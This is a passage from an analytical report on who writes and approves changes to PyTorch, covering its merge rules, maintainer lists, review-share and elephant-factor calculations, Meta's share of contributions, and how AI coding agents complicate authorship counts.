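A script that queried GitHub for merged pull requests would therefore find 623 and miss more than 17,000. The 623 would not be a fair sample either, since each must have reached the code by some unusual route. An approver who had handled 62 of them would seem to have a review share of 10%, regardless of how many of the missed pull requests they had handled.

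Counting labels is better but still inadequate, because the record is missing most of PyTorch's pull requests. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the developer drisspg (2026) had merged pull request 176,559 by 12 March. The record holds 16,557 issues and 44,850 pull requests, which together are about 35% of that number. For the past year, it has 5,243 pull requests and 17,009 commits, although a change normally needs a pull request to be merged. The 18,337 labels are enough to prove the figure of 623 wrong, but not to calculate review shares.

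Starting from the commits in the main code is more reliable, because their messages list the approvers on an "Approved by" line, as in PyTorch's *[mergebot] Amend messages for land checks*. A script can read these lines for every commit in the window without relying on GitHub's "merged" status.

When two people approve a change, both get full credit in their review shares, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The effective number requires shares that add up to exactly 100%, so for that calculation each approver should get half the credit. The approval line doesn't show whose approval the project's rule required. To count only those approvers, rather than everybody who clicked "approve", the script has to compare the names with PyTorch's merge_rules file as it stood on the day of the merge.

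### Coding agents as co-authors

By May 2026 many pull requests to PyTorch were AI-authored, according to the AI coding playbook that PyTorch (2026) published that month. At least three Triton commits from April and May 2026 credit Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a co-author. One of the three is a revert, and another is the commit that also credits "root", on a machine whose name includes "codex". A script that split credit for that commit equally among the names listed would give the human author a third.

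It makes more sense to leave agents off the list of people, credit their work to the person who submitted it, and mark the commit as AI-assisted. A separate row for Codex would repeat the mistake made with the merge bot, because a program used by dozens of people could top the ranking and make the project look more concentrated even though the same people were still responsible for it. Deleting the marked commits would be worse, because it would lower the totals only of developers who disclose their use of AI.

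The number of commits marked as AI-assisted is a minimum. Yang pointed readers to his own AI-assisted work on PyTorch by linking to merged pull requests with "claude code" in the description, which a search for co-author lines could miss. Other projects differ on what a disclosure should say and where it should go. The Academy Software Foundation, which hosts open-source film software, requires a line that begins "Assisted-by". LLVM, the compiler project on which Triton is built, accepts a note in the pull request or the commit message, and states that the purpose is to help reviewers, not to track which code is generated. In July 2026, several Bitcoin Core contributors backed a proposal, *doc: Discourage adding AI agents as commit (co)-authors* (2026), that would remove many such credits.

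A credit also doesn't show what the agent did. In a Python forum thread, *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?*, one participant pointed out that a "co-authored" tag doesn't specify whether Claude wrote the code, found the bug or suggested the feature. The agent's contribution to a marked commit could be anything from a one-line suggestion to a complete change that the submitter barely touched.

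### What authorship still measures, and why approvals are better

After this cleaning, a commit count shows who submitted changes and took responsibility for them. Under PyTorch's playbook, the author should read every line of code that AI writes for them. One person may also run agents that produce many pull requests in parallel, if the team has agreed that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time. That person's share of commits could rise much faster than their knowledge of the code.

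Meta's internal figures suggest how quickly this can change a count. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Over the same year, the amount of code in each human-submitted change roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. These figures cover Meta's own code and not PyTorch in particular, but PyTorch's playbook also describes a shortage of human review: "we are human review bottlenecked".

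That shortage is a good reason to count approvals. Agents can multiply proposed changes, but each one still needs an approver. As of May 2026, PyTorch did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code into its main repository and kept its experiments with such code in separate ones. Approvals may also be better evidence than commits of who understands the system. Yang argues that review within a team should now mainly help people agree on how the code ought to work, since an agent can make the mechanical corrections. A reviewer who works this way keeps learning about the system, which may not be true of an author who leaves the details to an agent.

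Approvals don't prove understanding either, and if changes to PyTorch are getting larger as they have at Meta, each approval covers more code than it used to. Review comments are becoming less informative too. Under the playbook, reviewers are supposed to ask an AI agent their questions first and bring only the unresolved ones to the author, so a careful reviewer may leave few comments. In October 2026 Yang wrote in PyTorch's developer log that Claude had been too aggressive as a code reviewer, and set out when it should request changes. Anyone who measures review activity by comments or change requests therefore has to exclude those made by bots as well.

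Approvals may soon need the same treatment. The May playbook included a plan for an open-source version of RADAR, a system at Meta that automatically approves low-risk changes. According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR had by then reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. At Meta, it does not handle human-written changes that touch open-source code. PyTorch's version would approve a change only if its author is a maintainer who can already approve changes to the same files. If PyTorch adopts it, anyone counting approvers should exclude these automatic approvals and treat each such change as one that only its author was required to read.

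## Who can approve changes to PyTorch, and who does

PyTorch's merge_rules file determines whose approval counts, and the project treats it as the true list of its maintainers. The file is in the same repository as the code. Each rule has a name, a set of file patterns, the accounts or teams that can approve changes to matching files, and the automated checks those changes must pass.

The linear algebra rule is typical. In the version of the file that PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge rules to yaml* created in about August 2022, it has ten patterns, covering the folder torch/linalg and related code, documentation and tests elsewhere. Three people can approve changes to these files. The author of a change must have signed Meta's contributor agreement, the code must meet the project's style rules, and a standard set of builds and tests must pass.

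When someone asks the bot to merge a pull request, the bot checks that a single rule's patterns cover every changed file and that someone on that rule's list has approved the request. If a linear algebra change also edits an unrelated file, approval from the three specialists is not enough, and someone with broader approval rights has to approve it.

Many projects use GitHub's CODEOWNERS file to require approval from particular people, but PyTorch uses it only to notify them. PyTorch's file begins with a warning: "Approvals from people in this file are not required for merges." Six people are notified when someone proposes an update to the Triton pin, but none of them has to approve it. CODEOWNERS therefore can't be used to count PyTorch's approvers.

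### From Facebook-only merges to outside approvers

In January 2021, only Facebook employees could complete a merge, because every merged pull request also updated the company's internal copy of PyTorch. According to an archived page of PyTorch maintainer notes, a maintainer from another organisation could comment to ask the bot to merge, which alerted an engineer on duty at Facebook. That engineer merged the change with "only cursory review" and trusted the maintainer's judgment about which test failures to ignore. These maintainers could make the same request for their own changes if someone else had accepted them. The Facebook engineer could presumably refuse, but judging by the notes, this step was close to a formality.

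PyTorch began to remove this step in early 2022. PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules* allowed changes in three areas to merge on GitHub before reaching Meta's copy. These were the exporter for ONNX (a file format for moving models between programs), the code that fuses several GPU operations into one, and the testing system. Five people could approve these changes, one for the exporter and two for each of the other areas. PyTorch then added a team of Meta employees called "metamates" so that work could proceed on GitHub and in Meta's internal review system at the same time.

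More people outside Meta gained approval rights that spring. PyTorch's *[GH1] Add linalg related changes to merge rules* let specialists from Quansight, a company that employs open-source developers, approve linear algebra changes. Under the "superuser" rule, by contrast, only Meta employees could approve changes, according to its description. Two similar changes covered fast Fourier transforms, which split a signal into frequencies, and sparse arrays, which store only nonzero values.

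PyTorch's reasons for choosing these areas suggest that Meta first gave outsiders control over code where a mistake would do the company little harm. Meta made little internal use of the Fourier transform module, according to PyTorch's *[GH1] Add FFT related changes to merge rules*. The sparse module was fairly new, and PyTorch assumed that little of Meta's internal code depended on it, according to PyTorch's *[GH1] Add sparse related changes to merge rules*.

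In 2023, PyTorch's *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module* extended the arrangement to functorch, a set of tools for transforming functions, for example to compute a separate gradient for each training example. People outside Meta could now approve functorch changes without approval from anyone at the company. But their work often required edits to core PyTorch files that the rule did not cover, and those edits still needed an approver with wider powers.

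PyTorch also created a class of "core reviewers" for people whose work did not fit one module. In *Add Skylion007 as a core reviewer*, Yang proposed giving this role to a contributor who was cleaning up the project's C++ code, which Yang said was too messy to run automated style checks on. Yang wanted the contributor to have review permissions to speed up the cleanup.

### How many people could approve what

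By August 2022 the file had grown from three areas and five people to 21 rules naming 49 people, two teams and a bot.

| Files covered | Who could approve changes |
|---|---|
| Everything | 4 core maintainers |
| Everything ("superuser" rule) | Any member of the "metamates" team |
| Testing system, scripts and tools | 2 people and a development infrastructure team |
| Distributed training | 10 people |
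| NVIDIA fusion code; mobile; sparse arrays; Apple GPUs | 4 people each |
| Linear algebra; probability distributions | 3 people each |
| ONNX exporter; Fourier transforms; lazy tensors; five modules for CPUs and mixed precision | 2 people each |
| Documentation | 1 person |
| Pinned test versions of TorchVision, TorchDynamo and XLA | A bot |

Seventeen of the rules let people approve changes to a particular part of the code, and nine of those rules listed only one or two people. The parts covered by those nine rules had few specialists, but the core maintainers and Meta's team could approve changes to any part of the code.

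Every training run depends on neural-network layers, optimisers and gradients, but in August 2022 most of the code for them had no specialised approval rule. Nearly all changes to this code therefore needed approval from one of four core maintainers or someone in the Meta group. Outsiders had gained real authority, but mostly over specialised code.

Some rules covered files that their names don't suggest. The Apple GPU rule covered native_functions.yaml, the central list of PyTorch's built-in operations. The rule for testing and tools covered the folder tools/autograd, which contains the formulas PyTorch uses to calculate gradients. It also covered the merge_rules file, so the people listed under that rule could approve changes to the lists of approvers.

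One approval was enough for such a change. In the autumn of 2022, PyTorch's *Update Reviewers for CPU-related Modules* needed only one approver to revise the lists for five modules and add a sixth. In April 2024, Gong (2024), in *[merge rules] add mkldnn_lowerings.py to CPU inductor rule*, extended a rule for PyTorch's compiler to another file, again with one approver. Some modules have since adopted stricter procedures for appointing people. For the build and testing module, PyTorch requires a vote of current maintainers and at least two business days between proposing a new maintainer and merging the change. Maintainers have to enforce this themselves, and the 2022 rules would not have made the bot wait for a vote.

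Outsiders cannot count everyone with approval rights, because GitHub shows the Meta team's membership only to people inside the organisation that owns it. A team open to Meta's PyTorch engineers could easily be larger than the 49 people named. Two people approved the change that created the August 2022 version, and neither is named in the file, so their authority presumably came from one of the teams.

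The file has grown since these counts. It was 342 lines long in August 2022, but the compiler rule that Gong edited in 2024 began at about line 374. The number of named approvers has probably risen too.

### Maintainers in June 2026

The project's public list of maintainers, last updated on 5 June 2026, is more recent but a less exact guide to permissions. The table counts the active maintainers in 25 of PyTorch's core modules, excluding people with emeritus status, who have stepped back from the role.

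| Active maintainers | Modules |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sparse arrays; nested tensors; Fourier transforms; Windows; PowerPC |
| 1 | Probability distributions; multiprocessing; linear algebra; Arm CPUs; support for external hardware |
| 2 | CUDA graph trees; model export; ahead-of-time compilation; quantization; AMD GPUs; C++ interface; core utilities; documentation |
| 3 | Neural-network layers; optimisers; Intel's CPU library |
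| 4 | TorchDynamo; ONNX exporter |
| 5 | Build and testing |
| 9 | Distributed training |

These 25 modules have 52 active maintainer entries, belonging to 45 people, and 79 emeritus entries. Ten of the modules have at most one active maintainer.

Several of those ten matter little to a frontier developer, who is unlikely to train on Windows or PowerPC chips. Distributed training, which matters a great deal, has the most maintainers. TorchDynamo, the part of the compiler that captures a user's Python code, has four. For some other important parts, the earlier source text of version 2.6, released in January 2025, lists three active maintainers for gradients, four for CUDA and five for TorchInductor, the part of the compiler that generates kernels. It also lists seven core maintainers, up from four in the 2022 rules.

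Three to nine people maintain each of the modules that large training runs use most, a small group for software that so much of the industry relies on. Some of them hold several roles. Alban Desmaison is the lead core maintainer, helps maintain layers, optimisers and the build system, and is the only active maintainer of multiprocessing, which lets a program run several processes at once.

A module can lose its maintainers quickly. Nested tensors, which store sequences of different lengths together, had five active maintainers in version 2.6 and none by June 2026. Three of those five still maintain other modules, so PyTorch has not lost their knowledge.

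The areas that PyTorch opened to outside specialists in 2022 have fared badly too. The August 2022 rules let seven people approve changes to linear algebra, Fourier transforms and sparse arrays. By June 2026, six of the seven had emeritus status in those modules, leaving one active maintainer for linear algebra and none for the other two. Some of this is ordinary turnover, since only four of the ten people named for distributed training were still active there. But distributed training had recruited replacements, and the other areas had not recruited enough.

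If the core maintainers and Meta's team still have the powers they had in 2022, they can approve changes to a module that has no active maintainer. An outside contributor's fix to the Fourier transform code, for example, would go to someone who can approve any change but may know little about that code. The greater danger is that people will approve changes they don't understand well, rather than that changes will stop.

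Emeritus maintainers can become active again. PyTorch had seven active maintainers for distributed training in April 2026 and nine by June, because one person had joined and another had returned from emeritus status.

The public list can also lag behind events. In April 2026 it still named Soumith Chintala as lead, about five months after he announced that he was leaving, though he may have kept the role for a time. The June version names Desmaison instead and drops "BDFL" (benevolent dictator for life) from the title. In 2023, PyTorch's *[PT-D] Update CODEOWNERS, merge_rules, and Persons-of-Interest* reconciled three separate lists that disagreed about two maintainers of distributed training.

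A careful count of who can approve changes would start from merge_rules, use the public list to see who is still active, and ignore CODEOWNERS. Finding out who actually approves them requires the commit history.

### Computing review shares

Nobody appears to have published review shares for PyTorch, although the data are public and the calculation is simple:

1. List the commits that reached the main code during the chosen period, and keep those whose message links to a pull request.
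2. Collect the account names from the "Approved by" line of each message.
3. Remove bots and combine accounts that belong to the same person.
4. For each person, divide the number of changes they approved by the total number of changes.

Older commits that went through Meta's internal system have a "Reviewed By" line instead of "Approved by", with internal usernames that may differ from the reviewers' GitHub usernames. A script that looked only for "Approved by" would miss these approvals and understate Meta employees' involvement.

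Step 3 matters because bots approve changes as well as write them. Every week, PyTorch's *update_slow_tests.py* script opens a pull request to update a list of slow tests, approves it, and instructs the merge bot to merge it. Counting these approvals would make an automated account look like a regular reviewer.

A small sample illustrates the calculation. It contains eleven commits from 2022 to 2024 that changed the merge_rules file, including those for linear algebra, Fourier transforms, sparse arrays and functorch. Twelve people gave these commits a total of 18 approvals.

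| Approver | Changes approved | Review share | Credit when approvers split each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikita Shulga | 4 of 11 | 36% | 2.67 |
| Omkar Salpekar | 3 of 11 | 27% | 2.50 |
| Alban Desmaison | 2 of 11 | 18% | 1.33 |
| Nine others | 1 of 11 each | 9% each | 0.33 to 1 each |

The review shares add up to 164% because five of the changes had more than one approver. The credits in the last column add up to 11. The effective number is the square of that total divided by the sum of the squared credits (121 ÷ 17.7), or about 6.8. The pony factor is 3 because the top two people together have 5.17 credits, just under half the total.

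Twelve people took part, but the work was about as concentrated as if seven had shared it equally. Shulga, Salpekar or both approved seven of the eleven changes, and six of the eleven had only one approver.

Two of the approvals in this sample cannot have counted under the rules. The contributor whom Yang proposed as a core reviewer approved his own appointment, alongside Chintala. One of the sparse-array specialists approved the change that let outside specialists approve sparse changes. GitHub lets anyone leave an approving review, and the merge bot copies the reviewers' names into the commit message whether or not the reviewers had authority. Removing these two approvals gives full credit for each change to the other approver and lowers the effective number from 6.8 to 5.8.

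In the sample, five of the people who approved changes in 2022 are missing from that August's list of named approvers. They probably had authority through a team, and counting only approvals from named individuals would exclude theirs.

The eleven commits were chosen because they concern one file, so they overrepresent the people who look after PyTorch's testing system, which includes that file. Ecosyste.ms counted 17,009 commits in the year to June 2026, and a script could read all of their approval lines in minutes. Checking which approvals satisfied a rule takes longer, because the file changes and the membership of its teams is hidden, but a random sample would be enough for this. With 400 commits, the 95% margin of error for someone who reviewed 10% of all commits is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points.

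That check is hard to automate correctly. seemethere's *Add merge rules engine for validating PRs before landing* proposed code that would read the rules, look up each team's members and compare them with a pull request's approvals. The reviewer asked where the rules' format was specified. He also pointed out that GitHub returns long lists one page at a time, so a program that reads only the first page can miss approvals or team members. An outside analyst writing a similar script could easily make the same mistake and get wrong numbers that look plausible.

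### What one approval proves

An approval shows that somebody with an account was willing to let a change in, but not how carefully they read it. Several features of PyTorch's process affect how much assurance an approval provides.

Authors often divide a large change into a stack of small pull requests, each building on the one before. This makes the work easier to review, but it also multiplies approvals. Suppose PyTorch merges 100 changes in a week, and one reviewer approves ten of them, all from one stack. Their review share is 10%. If the author had submitted the same work as one pull request, there would have been 91 changes and the reviewer's share would have been 1.1%. The PyTorch merge script recognises stacks made with a tool called ghstack by their branch names, and an analyst could use the same names to count each stack as one piece of work.

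Close colleagues may approve most of each other's work. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, but the 2022 rules did not stop two teammates from approving all of each other's. A teammate often knows the code best and can spot mistakes a stranger would miss, but may also share the author's wrong assumptions or be working to the same deadline.

Review shares do not reveal this pattern. Suppose 20 developers work in ten pairs, each making the same number of changes and approving only their partner's work. Everyone then has a review share of 5%, and the effective number is 20, the maximum for 20 reviewers. But only two people have seen any given change, and if one leaves, the other loses their only regular reviewer. To detect this, an analyst can calculate the share of each author's changes that their most frequent approver handled, which is 100% for everyone in this example.

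Besides approval, a PyTorch merge normally waits for the required checks, but according to PyTorch's *Bot commands*, the person asking for it can force it through "without checking anything" by giving a reason. Another option ignores checks that are currently failing. These options are useful when a test is broken for unrelated reasons, but when someone uses them, the approver's reading may be the only safeguard left. The required checks were also once minimal for the ONNX exporter, whose rule listed only the contributor agreement and the style check until PyTorch's *[GH1] Add builds as required status checks* changed it in 2022.

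Reverts give some idea of how often approved changes have problems, but a revert does not always mean the approver was careless. Two changes can each be correct and still fail when combined, and a reviewer of one would have no reason to suspect the other. A change can also pass every public test and then break something in Meta's internal code, which outside reviewers cannot see. Developers often correct a reverted change and merge it again. For example, PyTorch's *module names are made more consistent with POI page*, which added the rule for core maintainers, was a smaller version of an earlier, reverted change.

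Such second attempts can inflate review shares. If an author opens a new pull request for each attempt, the same approver may get credit two or three times for one change. An analyst can limit this by checking commit messages for references to earlier attempts, and by reporting the share of each person's approved changes that PyTorch later reverted. That share is not a fair way to rank reviewers, because people who handle risky code will have more reverts than people who approve documentation fixes.

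A low revert rate would not prove that reviewers were careful either. People revert a change when they notice a problem, usually because a test fails or a program crashes, so a silent error in a model's gradients may never prompt a revert.

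## Which employers the contributors and approvers work for

A project can have dozens of approvers and still depend on one company's budget. *Low-Maintenance Projects and Contributor Risk*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, warns that a project's contributors may appear diverse when they all work for the same organisation. The elephant factor measures this dependence as the smallest number of employers whose staff together made at least half of the contributions. It is calculated in the same way as the pony factor, but with each person's work added to their employer's total. In an example from CHAOSS's *Elephant Factor*, eight companies made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 commits. Half of the total is 1,237.5, and the top two companies made 1,433 between them, so the elephant factor is 2. A higher number means that the work is spread across more employers. CHAOSS's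 introduction to the measure states the reverse, but its formula is correct.

CHAOSS has separate measures for an employer's share of reviews or merges and for the number of its staff in maintainer, steering committee and board roles. Nearly all the published figures for PyTorch are about commits.

### Finding out who someone works for

Git does not record employers, so researchers have to infer them. Osborne and colleagues did this for PyTorch's history up to September 2022, starting with the domain of the email address on each commit. An address ending in fb.com, for example, pointed to Facebook. Because each commit records an email address, researchers can use this method to track someone's moves between employers. They cannot use it to identify the employer of someone who commits from a consumer address such as Gmail.

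For people whose addresses did not identify an employer, the researchers looked at GitHub profiles. They then left out people with fewer than five commits, checked the results for everyone else by hand, and searched the internet for missing employers. This took three of them a working week, and some contributors took ten minutes each.

Email domains identified an employer for only 37.0% of PyTorch's contributors, but automation labelled 83.9% of the project's commits correctly, presumably because the busiest contributors tend to use work addresses. The figure was 92.0% for Google's TensorFlow but only 39.5% for Transformers, a library of ready-made models from the start-up Hugging Face. When the researchers reviewed 300 of their final labels, 100 from each project, they found five inconsistencies. That is good agreement, but the review would miss an error if the reviewers relied on the same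 outdated profile.

Even with an error rate of 16%, we can conclude that Meta wrote most of PyTorch, but we cannot reliably rank the other companies, because together they made only about 16% of the commits by company staff.

Relying on email alone also overstates Meta's share. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, found that about 15% of the addresses used by Meta's PyTorch contributors did not reveal an employer, compared with 31% for chip makers and 37% for other companies. Suppose that Meta staff made 70 of 100 commits and chip makers made the other 30. If the same rates applied to commits, an analyst could identify the employer for 59 of Meta's commits and 21 of the chip makers', and Meta's share would appear to be 74%.

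Few people fill in the employer field on their profiles, according to CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide*, and those who do may write the same company's name differently, as "IBM", "International Business Machines" or "IBM GmbH". The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects for running software in data centres, employs a full-time contractor to keep its affiliation records up to date.

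### Meta's dominance up to 2022

By September 2022, Meta staff had made 84% of the PyTorch commits that Osborne and colleagues could assign to a company. Quansight had made 5%, NVIDIA 3% and Microsoft 2%. These percentages leave out volunteers, who made 5% of all commits, and people with unknown affiliations, who made 2%. Including them lowers Meta's share to about 78%.

| | PyTorch (Meta) | TensorFlow (Google) | Transformers (Hugging Face) |
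|---|---|---|---|
| Host's share of company commits | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Host's share of all commits, calculated from the study's figures | 78% | 73% | 81% |
| Host's share of lines of code from companies | 84% | 34% | 94% |
| Host's share of contributors with at least five commits | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Pony factor, by commits | 43 | 78 | 5 |
| Elephant factor, by commits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PyTorch's 43 most active contributors wrote half of its commits, but a single decision by Meta could have had a larger effect than losing all 43. The effective number of employers was about 1.4.

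TensorFlow looks just as concentrated by commits but much less so by lines of code. Google wrote 34% of the lines, NVIDIA 15% and Intel 12%, which gives an elephant factor of 3. However, the researchers removed bot commits, which may have included some of Google's lines.

The researchers also linked contributors who had changed the same file during the same release cycle, then identified the core of this network, the group whose members had the most links to one another. In all three projects, the host company employed a larger share of the core than of the whole network. In 2022, Meta employed 31% of the people in PyTorch's network and 42% of those in its core, compared with 50% and 68% for Google in TensorFlow, and 9% and 38% for Hugging Face in Transformers. Meta's 31% is much lower than the 61% in the table, but the two figures cover different periods and may be based on different minimum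 levels of activity.

Companies other than Meta also worked with each other directly on PyTorch. On a scale where 1 means that all collaboration runs through a single company, PyTorch scored 0.73 in 2018 and 0.44 in 2022, when Transformers scored 0.80. If Meta withdrew from PyTorch, engineers at other companies would at least be used to changing the same files.

### Closed meetings and contract work

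Osborne and colleagues interviewed ten people who had contributed to the three projects while working for companies other than the hosts. One, who had worked on making PyTorch run well on an employer's GPUs, described private meetings with Meta every two weeks, where the companies shared release plans and priorities. This contributor's team also competed with AMD for Meta's support. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the team down, the team would urge Meta to confine AMD's changes to AMD's part of the codebase.

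Meta therefore had to settle disputes between rivals, which gave it power that commit counts don't measure. The chip makers had some power too, because Meta wanted PyTorch to run efficiently on their hardware. People outside these meetings had much less power. The same contributor had found it hard to work on chip makers' proposals that referred to unreleased products.

These meetings also limit what approval counts can show. If two companies have already agreed on a feature in private, the person who approves the pull request may be checking only the implementation.

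Companies sometimes pay for work done by another company's employees. Meta contracted Quansight to work on PyTorch, and a Quansight employee told the researchers that an observer would probably take the two companies' developers for "one big team". If all of Quansight's commits came under that contract, Meta paid for 89% of company commits, not 84%. The contract also affects the count of approvers, because Meta may have been paying for the work of the Quansight specialists who gained approval rights over linear algebra in 2022.

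Attribution can also credit a company with work it did not ask for. One interviewee contributed to PyTorch through a work account but considered it a hobby.

A company that owns a project can also change its licence. Hugging Face did this with text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, without consulting outside contributors. One interviewee's company and several others responded by creating their own version. The interviewee's company also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects. The interviewee thought this would never have happened at a project run by a foundation.

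The researchers sent 350 invitations to get these ten interviews and did not interview anyone at the host companies, so Meta's account of the meetings is missing.

### What changed when PyTorch left Meta

On 12 September 2022, the Linux Foundation (2022) announced that PyTorch would move from Meta to a new PyTorch Foundation. AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and NVIDIA were the founding members. Meta said in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) that a diverse board would ensure open decisions "for many years to come". The board handled business matters and left technical decisions to the maintainers.

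Yue and Nagle used the move to test a theory about control. A chip maker that spends years making PyTorch work on its hardware takes a risk if one company can later drop support for that hardware. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch faces less risk, because it relies on features that all users share. If the theory is right, reducing Meta's control should lead chip makers to contribute more but have little effect on other companies.

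The researchers tracked whether each of 4,138 contributors made a commit each month from April 2020 to September 2023, across PyTorch's main repository and dozens of related ones. They then compared how this changed for different groups. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because Meta had already told some companies about the plan.

The table shows the average chance that a contributor was active in a given month, calculated from their regression results.

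| Contributor's employer | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' staff became about twice as likely to contribute. Yue and Nagle report an increase of only 47.1% because they divided by the level after the change instead of the level before it. The same error makes their increase for all outside companies 25.7% instead of about 35%.

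Meta staff became slightly less likely to contribute compared with people who had no known company, but the size of the drop depends on when the comparison starts. The drop was 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers started the comparison in April 2021, it was 1.4 points and statistically significant. Overall, the project gained very few active contributors.

Unlike other chip makers, NVIDIA contributed less after the move, despite having a seat on the board. Yue and Nagle suggest that it already had enough influence over PyTorch not to fear losing support.

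ChatGPT's release in late 2022, rather than the move, could explain the increase, since it made AI software more valuable to every chip maker. To test this, the researchers looked at TensorFlow, which had not changed its governance, and found no similar increase. The gap between chip makers and other companies widened by 9.8 points more in PyTorch than in TensorFlow, which is good evidence that something specific to PyTorch was responsible.

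However, PyTorch also changed its approval rules in 2022 to let some outsiders approve code without Meta's involvement. Yue and Nagle write that only Meta employees could complete merges as late as July 2024, which conflicts with those rules. Chip makers may have contributed more because it had become easier to get their code accepted, whether or not they cared about the foundation. The comparison with TensorFlow cannot separate these explanations, because the foundation and the new rules both applied only to PyTorch.

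The result is also weaker in the main repositories, which matter most here. When the researchers considered only those, the difference fell from 9.8 to 6.3 points and was only marginally significant. This left out, for example, nearly all of Google's contributions, which went to a separate repository for running PyTorch on TPUs.

The fall in Meta's contributions is even harder to explain. Meta chose when to give up control and may already have planned to spend less on PyTorch. It also announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022. Yue and Nagle write in their abstract that the move led to a small decrease in Meta's contributions, but acknowledge later in the paper that they cannot give this result a clear causal interpretation.

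They also divided PyTorch's code into 158 areas and compared Meta's commits in each with those of other companies, before and after the move. Where Meta made 100 fewer commits, other companies made about 24 fewer on average. This is only a correlation, and a finished feature needs less work from everyone, but the result gives little reason to expect that other companies would automatically take over if Meta withdrew.

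### More recent figures

For PyTorch's whole history up to 2024, Yue and Nagle attribute 71% of commits to Meta, 18% to other companies and 11% to everyone else. This appears to be the latest published breakdown. Meta's share is lower than the 78% for the period to September 2022, but the newer figure also covers more repositories, so the difference does not show how far Meta's share has fallen. The method overstates Meta's share by counting all of a person's commits as Meta's if that person ever worked there, and understates it by missing Meta employees who used personal email addresses and whose profiles did not name the company.

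Newer sources give totals without employer shares. *Co-Evolution*, an April 2026 presentation by the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, Mark Collier, reports more than 12,000 contributors from more than 2,000 organisations in PyTorch's community. It credits the Linux Foundation's dashboard, but the dashboard's *PyTorch Foundation* page lists 39,981 contributors and 5,666 organisations. The two sets of figures probably cover different periods or kinds of activity. Both contributor totals are far larger than the 583 contributors to version 2.15.

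The number of organisations can also rise without anyone new joining. Someone with several affiliations counts towards each organisation under the rules in the Linux Foundation's *Organization Contribution Index*, an older guide to its statistics. The dashboard's "organization dependency" measure, which identifies the organisations behind at least 51% of contributions, is more useful. It is nearly the same as the elephant factor, but by default it covers all activity, so comments and issues could hide one company's dominance of the code.

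Foundation membership is an even weaker guide to who writes or approves code. The PyTorch Foundation (2026) reported that it had 33 member organisations by February 2026. Six companies (Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA) were providing or preparing to provide engineers, hardware or expertise for its testing system. Merges normally wait for the tests, so they depend on this support in a way that commits do not show.

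### Estimating Meta's share of approvals

Nobody appears to have published the share of PyTorch changes that each company's staff approve, but some maintainers' employers are public. The PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* from August 2026 list Alban Desmaison and Edward Yang as research engineers at Meta. In February, the foundation described Joe Spisak as a Meta product director and a PyTorch core maintainer. PyTorch's release notes list Nikita Shulga's employer as Thinking Machines Lab. That makes three of these four maintainers Meta employees, but four people who happen to appear in announcements are not a representative sample. Counting people also gives a product director the same weight as someone who approves changes every day.

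A rough estimate can instead start from who writes the changes:

Meta's share of approvals = (Meta's share of changes × the fraction of those that Meta staff approve) + (everyone else's share × the fraction of those that Meta staff approve)

The first input in the table is based on the published commit shares, with a lower value in case Meta's share has kept falling. The other two are assumptions. Teammates usually review each other's work, so Meta staff probably approve most changes by their colleagues. They probably also approve many outside changes, because under the 2022 rules most core code needed approval from a core maintainer or someone in Meta's team.

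| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes written by Meta staff | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Fraction of those that Meta staff approve | 85% | 95% | 98% |
| Fraction of other changes that Meta staff approve | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| **Meta's share of approvals** | **67%** | **85%** | **94%** |

The estimate is too rough to show whether Meta's share of approvals is higher than its share of commits, although it is in the middle case. In all three cases, Meta's staff give more than half of the approvals, so the elephant factor for approvals is 1. Their share would fall to 50% only under quite different assumptions, for example if they wrote half of the changes and approved 80% of those and 20% of the rest.

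An analyst could replace these assumptions with data in a few days. In a random sample of 400 merged changes, a share of 85% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 80 different people had approved those changes, and finding each person's employer took ten minutes, the lookups would take about 13 hours.

### Why job changes distort both shares

Approvals are harder to assign to an employer than commits. A commit includes the email address its author used at the time, but an "Approved by" line has only a GitHub username. The account's profile shows at best where the person works now.

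Shulga had 24% of the approval credit in the sample of eleven changes to PyTorch's merge rules from 2022 to 2024, when he worked at Meta. A script that used his current employer would instead assign that 24% to Thinking Machines Lab, which was founded in 2025.

Yue and Nagle's method would produce the opposite error. It permanently assigns anyone who ever worked at Meta to Meta, so it would still count Shulga's approvals as Meta's today. They found that only 0.6% of email addresses pointed to a different company from the one assigned, and concluded that such errors were rare. But this check misses anyone who used a personal address before or after changing jobs.

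A better method is to find commits the approver wrote around the time of the approval and use the email addresses on those. The analyst will still need to manually check people who review a lot but write little code, and should record a start and end date for each job.

Even with perfect dates, a change in the shares can be misleading. Suppose someone who approves 10% of PyTorch's changes leaves Meta for another company and keeps reviewing at the same rate. Meta's share of approvals falls by 10 percentage points, so PyTorch looks less dependent on one employer. It is less exposed to a decision by Meta, but it has no more approvers than before, and the new employer may give that person less time for reviews. The new employer also gains a tenth of PyTorch's approvals by hiring one person. This doesn't require a vote from the project, because maintainers keep their status when they change jobs.

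## Who approves changes to JAX and Triton

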